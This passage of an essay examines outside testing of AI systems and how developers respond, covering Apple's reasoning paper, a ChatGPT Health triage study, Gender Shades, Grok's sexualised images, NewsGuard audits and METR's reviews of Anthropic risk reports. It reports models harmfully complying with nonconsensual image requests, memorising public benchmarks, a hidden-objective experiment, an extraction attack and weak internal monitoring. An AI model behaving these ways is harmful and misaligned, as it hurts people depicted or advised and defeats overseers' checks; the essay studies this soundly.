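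On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the tower puzzle hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits, and many readers took the paper as proof that such models don't really reason.

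The best-known objection came within days from Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In a comment that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a coauthor, Lawsen argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers. Apple required a complete list of moves, and two of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. Lawsen estimated that they would reach this limit at seven or eight disks.

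That estimate was wrong, because it assumed that the answer grows with the square of the number of moves. A list of moves grows in proportion to their number. At about ten tokens a move, the answers would take roughly this much space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The limit makes 13 disks impossible, but the models already scored about zero with ten. Lawsen later said the comment had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

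The objection about space is still partly valid. Some models stopped early and wrote that the list was getting too long, which isn't the same as being unable to work it out. Small errors also accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 moves for ten disks, and at 99% its chance is practically zero. A score that requires a perfect list can therefore collapse even if the model's ability at each step stays the same.

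The comment's second objection was correct. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three, yet Apple scored the models as failing these impossible puzzles. This error invalidates the results for six or more pairs, but it doesn't explain why Claude had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

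In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing tests. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when they could solve the tower a few moves at a time, so limited output space doesn't fully explain the failures. On solvable river crossings, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Crossings with that many pairs are solvable only if the boat holds at least four, and a boat that size allows a simple repeating pattern, so the result doesn't show that the models could plan a difficult crossing. Later in 2025, a team at the technology company Cognizant solved a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error by having separate model calls vote on each step.

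Only a narrower finding survived, that models from early 2025 often went wrong in long sequences of exact steps, even when they had enough room to finish. The broader claim about an "illusion" did not follow from it, and the models tested are now long out of date.

### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of the chatbot's advice on how urgently someone needs care (triage). Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. The researchers gave the chatbot 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

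The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in 52% of emergency responses it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, for example by telling patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice changed were about 12 times as high when a relative played down the symptoms. Its suicide crisis messages appeared less reliably when patients described a specific method than when they didn't.

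The 52% failure rate probably rests on very few emergencies. The more exact figure, 51.6%, fits 33 failures in 64 responses, which would mean four cases with 16 versions each. If so, two badly handled cases could account for nearly all the failures. When counting cases instead of responses, two failures in four are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study is good evidence that the chatbot mishandled certain emergencies, but a poor basis for saying it misses half of all emergencies.

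OpenAI welcomed independent research but objected that the study didn't reflect how people normally use the product. It said users can ask follow-up questions and add details, whereas the researchers judged a single response. It also said it keeps updating its models.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera tested a similar objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026). The original prompts made the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and discouraged it from asking questions. The new team gave 17 cases to five general models, both in that format and as ordinary patient messages. Ordinary messages raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points overall. Requiring a letter sometimes had a much larger effect, with three models scoring between 0% and 24% when they had to pick one and 100% when they answered freely. These models had recommended emergency care in words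 while choosing a letter for less urgent care.

The retest supports OpenAI's objection to the headline figure, but it did not use ChatGPT Health, so it can't show how that product would have answered the original cases in free text. The format also seems less likely to explain the erratic crisis messages. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by running all 60 cases as ordinary conversations and publishing the transcripts. It could also publish how often real users ask a follow-up question, since someone told to wait two days may close the app.

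### What a fair reply process requires

Both disputes depended on details that a developer or an outside expert could have checked before publication. An evaluator should therefore send the developer enough to reproduce the result, including the exact prompts, settings, scoring rules and answers. Apple published enough detail for outsiders to find the impossible puzzles within days. If the developers had raised the problem two weeks before publication, Apple could have removed those puzzles. If the triage researchers had discussed the lettered answers with OpenAI early on, they could have added a free-text version, which would have shown whether OpenAI's main objection was right.

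The developer also needs a deadline for responding. Apple's tests used puzzles, so waiting a month to publish the results would not have harmed the public. Patients were already using ChatGPT Health, so two weeks would have been more reasonable for its evaluation, with a shorter wait if someone was in immediate danger. Without a deadline, a developer could delay publication indefinitely by releasing a new model and asking for a new test.

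A developer may reply to an evaluation but must not be able to block its publication. If OpenAI could have blocked the triage study because the format was unrealistic, the public would also have lost the findings about relatives and crisis messages. Blocking Apple's paper would have suppressed the Tower of Hanoi results along with the invalid river crossings. The evaluator should correct factual errors and consider every objection, then decide what to publish.

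Publishing a developer's reply lets readers judge it. GAO did this well by printing the companies' letters and its evaluation of them. Readers of Apple's paper had to rely on a comment that had its own errors, when Anthropic or OpenAI could have explained in a reply how the models were meant to handle long answers. OpenAI's reply to the triage study reached most people as a few sentences in news stories. A full reply alongside the paper would have let OpenAI explain which cases it disputed, and readers would have noticed if it named none.

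Finally, both sides should disclose financial interests and competing products. Apple sells its own AI and also offers ChatGPT on iPhones, so it was both OpenAI's competitor and its partner. Lawsen's employer got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, whose model Apple had criticised. Mount Sinai runs hospitals that treat emergencies, and its medical school gives students access to ChatGPT. These interests don't change which puzzles were impossible or what the chatbot told a patient. Disclosure would mainly have helped readers decide which judgements to check, such as Apple's choice of title or Mount Sinai's choice of format.

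Rivals can reduce the problem by taking the same test themselves. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, when they agreed to test each other's models and published together. Each had an incentive to find faults in the other's models, but also a reason to be gentle, because the other was about to publish findings about it. Meta had no such check when it tested rival chatbots using fake teenage accounts.

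When an objection turns out to be right after publication, the evaluator should correct the claim where people first read it, keep the original available and tell any outlet that repeated it. For Apple, this would mean removing the impossible river crossings and redrawing the graph. If only the product has changed, the evaluator should add a dated update instead, because the original result remains true of the model tested. GAO should do this if its methods no longer work on Google's newer models.

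## Whether uninvited tests change what developers do

All four companies in GAO's covert test said they had since improved their products. Their letters don't show whether an attack plan is harder to get now, and someone would have to repeat the test to find out.

A test makes a developer more accountable only if several steps follow. People must notice the finding, and someone with power over the developer, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer, must demand an answer. The developer must then change the system, and a retest must confirm that the change worked. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) makes the related point that measuring a system's performance isn't enough, because assessors also need to know why they are assessing it and what they want to achieve. GAO's test is about halfway through these steps. It made the news, and a senator promised hearings.

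### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that naming companies changes what they do predates ChatGPT by several years. In 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of one government benchmark, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. So Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

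On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the companies a draft that left out company names. The study became public in February 2018 with the names included. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named. The table gives the error rates.

| Company | Named in the original study? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
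|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions of their products, which improved most on darker-skinned women. By 2018 all three had lower overall error rates than Amazon or Kairos.

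This comparison is not a randomised trial. Buolamwini and Gebru picked the original three companies for reasons such as market share, while the follow-up added Kairos because it had responded publicly to the study and Amazon because police were using its product. More importantly, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the table would look the same even if Amazon's error rate had fallen by 20 points since then. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't say how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

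The companies' own statements are better evidence of what caused the updates. Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they announced them. Biometric Update reported that Microsoft had expanded and revised its training and benchmarking data, begun collecting more diverse data and improved the classifier. These changes closely match the criticism, though companies may credit their critics for work they had already planned. For Face++, there is little evidence beyond the timing. It released its new version a day after Microsoft, and Raji and Buolamwini found little response from the company, though they looked only at English-language sources.

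The effect of public naming is also hard to separate from that of private notice. IBM released its new version 66 days after the researchers contacted it, only two weeks after The New York Times covered the study. Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results when the study came out, so IBM had probably done most of the work before the public heard about the problem, though it may have hurried because it knew publication was coming.

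IBM's figures show why an outsider should do the retest. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its product was at least 99% confident. Both numbers may be correct, but a customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 16.97%.

The improvement had limits. The researchers had not shared their photographs, so the companies couldn't train on them directly, but the published study gave enough detail to rebuild the set. A 2019 NIST study examined 189 algorithms for a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. With some of them, false matches were up to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. IBM's attempt to diversify its data also created a new problem, because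 it used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Campaigners had often cited Gender Shades, but the companies acted during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. The study probably helped make them willing to give up face recognition, but it would be a stretch to say it caused their decisions.

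### Which audits lead to consequences

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, compared the effects of 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with those of audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that academic audits rarely had a clear effect and that journalists' audits had the most. For example, they credit reporting by ProPublica and The Markup with inspiring regulatory action, including a US Justice Department settlement that made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing ads.

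The comparison is biased in favour of journalists because it sets hundreds of conference papers, most of them obscure, against two of the most prominent newsrooms that do this work, which are prominent partly because their investigations had consequences. A random sample of newspaper investigations would include many that nobody acted on. Birhane and colleagues also counted media coverage as an impact, and a newsroom gets some of that simply by publishing. These biases don't explain a pattern they noticed among the academic studies, where the ones that led to the most visible changes had usually called out a company publicly and been taken up by reporters, activists or regulators.

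The case of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, shows how much a developer's response can depend on outside pressure. HireVue hired a consultancy, ORCAA, to audit one of its products, and set the scope of the audit itself. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting what ORCAA had found. Researchers call this audit-washing, where a company uses an audit to look accountable without changing much.

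Regulators can demand an answer from developers. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Campaign groups usually have to persuade a court or a minister to demand one. Birhane and colleagues credit Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit, with overturning an algorithm that graded school leavers in 2020. Foxglove supported a legal challenge, but thousands of students were also protesting and Scotland had already abandoned a similar scheme, so it is hard to know how much the challenge contributed.

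Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit has more effect when it names a target and makes a specific demand. They think this matters more than whether the auditor works inside or outside the company, or before or after release. The pharmacists' association could apply this by asking for a warning on 14 listed drug combinations by a certain date, because anyone can then check whether the developer has added it. A developer could easily agree to "make the chatbot safer" and then ignore the request.

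Developers often have no legal duty to respond to an uninvited test. California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues explain that these cover only death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Even the break-in at Hugging Face didn't qualify. An alarming test result therefore creates no reporting duty under that law, so the tester has to find someone else who can insist on an answer.

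### Grok's sexualised images

Grok began posting a wave of sexualised images publicly on X in late December 2025, so outsiders could study them without prompting it themselves. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected a sample in the first week and found that just over half the images showed people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing.

The response was unusually fast.

| January 2026 | Event |
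|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 9 | X limits Grok's image replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X says it will stop all users from having Grok edit real people into revealing clothing |
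| 22 | CCDH estimates that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days |

The CCDH estimate, the most widely quoted number in the affair, came eight days after X announced restrictions, so it can't have caused them. At most it helped keep pressure on X. The earlier outside counts could have influenced X, but women were complaining about pictures of themselves at the same time, and reporters could see the pictures without anyone's analysis.

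The case for crediting governments is stronger. X made its first change on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and Malaysia and Indonesia both restored access after X told them about its new measures. X was losing users in these two large countries, which gave it a concrete reason to satisfy their governments. A reasonable reading is that public evidence drew the regulators' attention and their pressure led X to change. Nobody can say how much later the regulators would have acted without AI Forensics.

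Reuters then retested Grok. Nine Reuters reporters gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person in the picture had not consented. Everyone pictured had in fact agreed, so the test produced no new victims. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

That is a fall from 82% to 67%, which could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if nothing had changed. More importantly, Grok still complied with two-thirds of the requests two weeks after X announced its restrictions. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing images in such large numbers. So X seems to have fixed the public account, but people could still get the images privately from the chatbot.

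### NewsGuard's repeated audits

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, began monthly audits of ten leading chatbots in July 2024. Each month it took ten false claims circulating online and tested every chatbot on each one in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request from someone trying to spread it. This gave 30 answers per chatbot.

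The chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. This rise suggests that repeated audits alone were not enough to make developers improve the chatbots.

The increase may overstate how much the chatbots worsened. They declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 but never in 2025, so the share of prompts where they corrected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Excluding refusals, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 in 69) to 35%, which is less than a doubling. The false claims tested also changed from month to month, so those of August 2025 may have been harder.

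NewsGuard attributed the scores to chatbots gaining web search, which let them answer questions about recent events but also led them to unreliable sites. If that is right, the scores changed because developers had changed their products for commercial reasons. No developer appears to have publicly credited the monthly audits with a particular fix.

For the first year NewsGuard published only combined results, saying the problem affected the whole industry. Customers couldn't tell which chatbot was worst, and no company had a score to defend. NewsGuard named the chatbots in August 2025, when Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Inflection's chatbot did so in 57%, a difference far too large to be chance. But ChatGPT's 40% and Copilot's 37% differed by only one answer out of 30, and the 95% interval for ChatGPT runs from about 23% to 59%. A company whose score fell from 40%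 to 30% the next month could announce a large improvement when the drop was only chance.

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots on a similar subject with their own prompts and found disinformation in 5% of answers. They argued that chatbots mostly cited Pravda where better sources were scarce, and they criticised NewsGuard for not making its prompts available. NewsGuard had a reason to keep them private, since developers could train their models to pass the test. But it also licenses data on false claims to AI companies, so a high failure rate helps to advertise its product, and outsiders need a way to check its figures. It could let an independent group inspect the prompts without publishing them.

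### Repairs that fit the test

Developers can improve their results on a published test without fixing the fault it exposed. For example, researchers published the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT in 2023, and within days users who tried the prompt got a warning that it might break OpenAI's rules. The researchers had cautioned that blocking the prompt would not remove the memorised text from the model. They later extracted more of it by fine-tuning ChatGPT, which bypassed the block.

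Benchmarks have the same problem. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote a new set of school arithmetic questions to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had learned the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this. An improvement on a public test may therefore be real, but a tester who reuses published prompts can't tell whether it is. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

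A narrow fix, such as blocking one prompt, still has some value, because fewer people will bother with an attack if they need a week to find a new prompt. It does harm when the developer or a reporter says that blocking the prompt solved the problem.

### Who gets tested, and who benefits

Testers tend to study the systems and data they can access. Birhane and colleagues note that most companies don't disclose their training data, so researchers audit public datasets and try to generalise from them. One audit of Proctorio, a company that monitors students during exams, tested OpenCV, an open-source program on which Proctorio built its product. Some safety researchers turned to Llama models because they feared account bans.

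The public record probably contains more faults in open models than in closed ones, regardless of which are worse. A company that gives outsiders generous access may get more bad headlines than a secretive competitor, which gives it a reason to offer less next time. Evaluators can best guard against these problems by reporting how much testing each system received along with its faults. For example, a system with 30 flaws found in 10,000 attempts has a better record than one with five found in 100.

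Security vendors can add to the distortion while reporting true results. In January 2025 Cisco, which sells software for protecting AI systems, reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had complied with all 50 harmful requests in a test. Many headlines mentioned only this 100% rate. In the same test, Meta's Llama 3.1 had complied with 96%, or 48 of the 50, and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%. Readers could easily have concluded that R1 was uniquely dangerous, although Llama 3.1, an American model that companies were already using, had complied with only two fewer requests. OpenAI's o1-preview had complied with 26%. This was arguably the more useful finding, because it showed that developers could do much better.

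Cisco had published the other results, so the press is partly to blame. But a vendor decides when to test and which results to put first, and Cisco had little reason to launch a campaign about models its customers had stopped worrying about. Its rivals have similar incentives, so published results, taken together, are a poor guide to which developer is safest.

### What outsiders can't see

Uninvited testers can also judge a developer too favorably. Anthropic publishes reports assessing the risks from its own models, and it gave METR a fuller internal version of the August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to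 Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An outsider who read the public report carefully would therefore have formed too favourable a view. Prompting Claude could not have corrected it, because the monitoring applies to Anthropic's internal use of its models.

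This was an invited evaluation. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, which makes the unfavourable finding about monitoring easier to believe. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says the small changes it made after Anthropic's feedback did not alter any conclusion.

METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR based that judgement partly on Anthropic's non-public data, and a customer would have had little chance of reaching the same conclusion.

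The same risk report disclosed a lapse that testers of the public product could not have found. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters were on for ordinary accounts, so testing through those accounts would not have revealed the lapse.

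Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and a team limited to the API did not. One experiment can't show how often access would make this difference, but the result fits what METR found at Anthropic.

Invited reviewers can also lead a developer to make changes. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. That revision would change Anthropic's written argument, but readers would still need evidence that the company had changed its practices.

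### Estimating the effect of being named

Suppose a campaign group tests several chatbots and finds that each gives dangerous advice in 40% of its answers. The group publishes its prompts and names one developer. Six months later it retests all the chatbots, using both the published prompts and new ones it has kept private.

| | Failures before | Failures after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named developer, published prompts | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
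| Named developer, fresh prompts | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Unnamed developers, fresh prompts | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The group will be tempted to announce that naming the developer cut dangerous answers by 25 points. But the developer improved by only 12 points on prompts it hadn't seen, and the unnamed developers improved by 10 without any publicity. The estimated effect of being named is

(40 − 28) − (40 − 30) = 2 points.

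Of the original 25 points, 13 appear only on the published prompts, 10 reflect progress across the industry, and 2 might be due to naming.

This calculation assumes that the named developer would have improved by the same 10 points as the others if nobody had named it. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and the group can't prove it. It would be wrong if the named developer had already been planning a major safety update, for example. *Actionable Auditing* can't support the same calculation because it has no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos.

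The estimate would also be too low if the unnamed developers had improved because they feared being next. Suppose that fear accounted for 4 points of their 10-point improvement. Without any publication, every developer would have improved by 6 points, so publication added 6 points to the named developer's improvement instead of 2. This is a realistic concern because Raji and Buolamwini think that companies respond to criticism of their competitors.

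The two-point difference is also well within the margin of error. With 500 fresh prompts for each group in each round, the 95% margin is about 8 points, so naming the developer could have made it anywhere from 6 points worse to 10 points better. The campaign group would need roughly 17,500 prompts per group per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point effect. Even then, the result would cover only one named developer, and another might react quite differently.

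The fresh prompts have to be as hard as the published ones. To make the two sets equally hard on average, the group can write all the prompts before it starts, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. It should test both halves in the first round, without letting the developers see which answers it scored. It should also date the results, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

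A group that tests a dozen developers could draw lots to decide which six to name first, then name the rest three months later. That would be close to a randomised trial, and the group would no longer have to assume parallel trends. But customers of the other six would be warned three months later than they could have been. That delay might be acceptable if the fault is a chatbot getting historical dates wrong. If the fault could kill someone, the group should name every developer immediately, even though nobody could then measure exactly how much the naming achieved.
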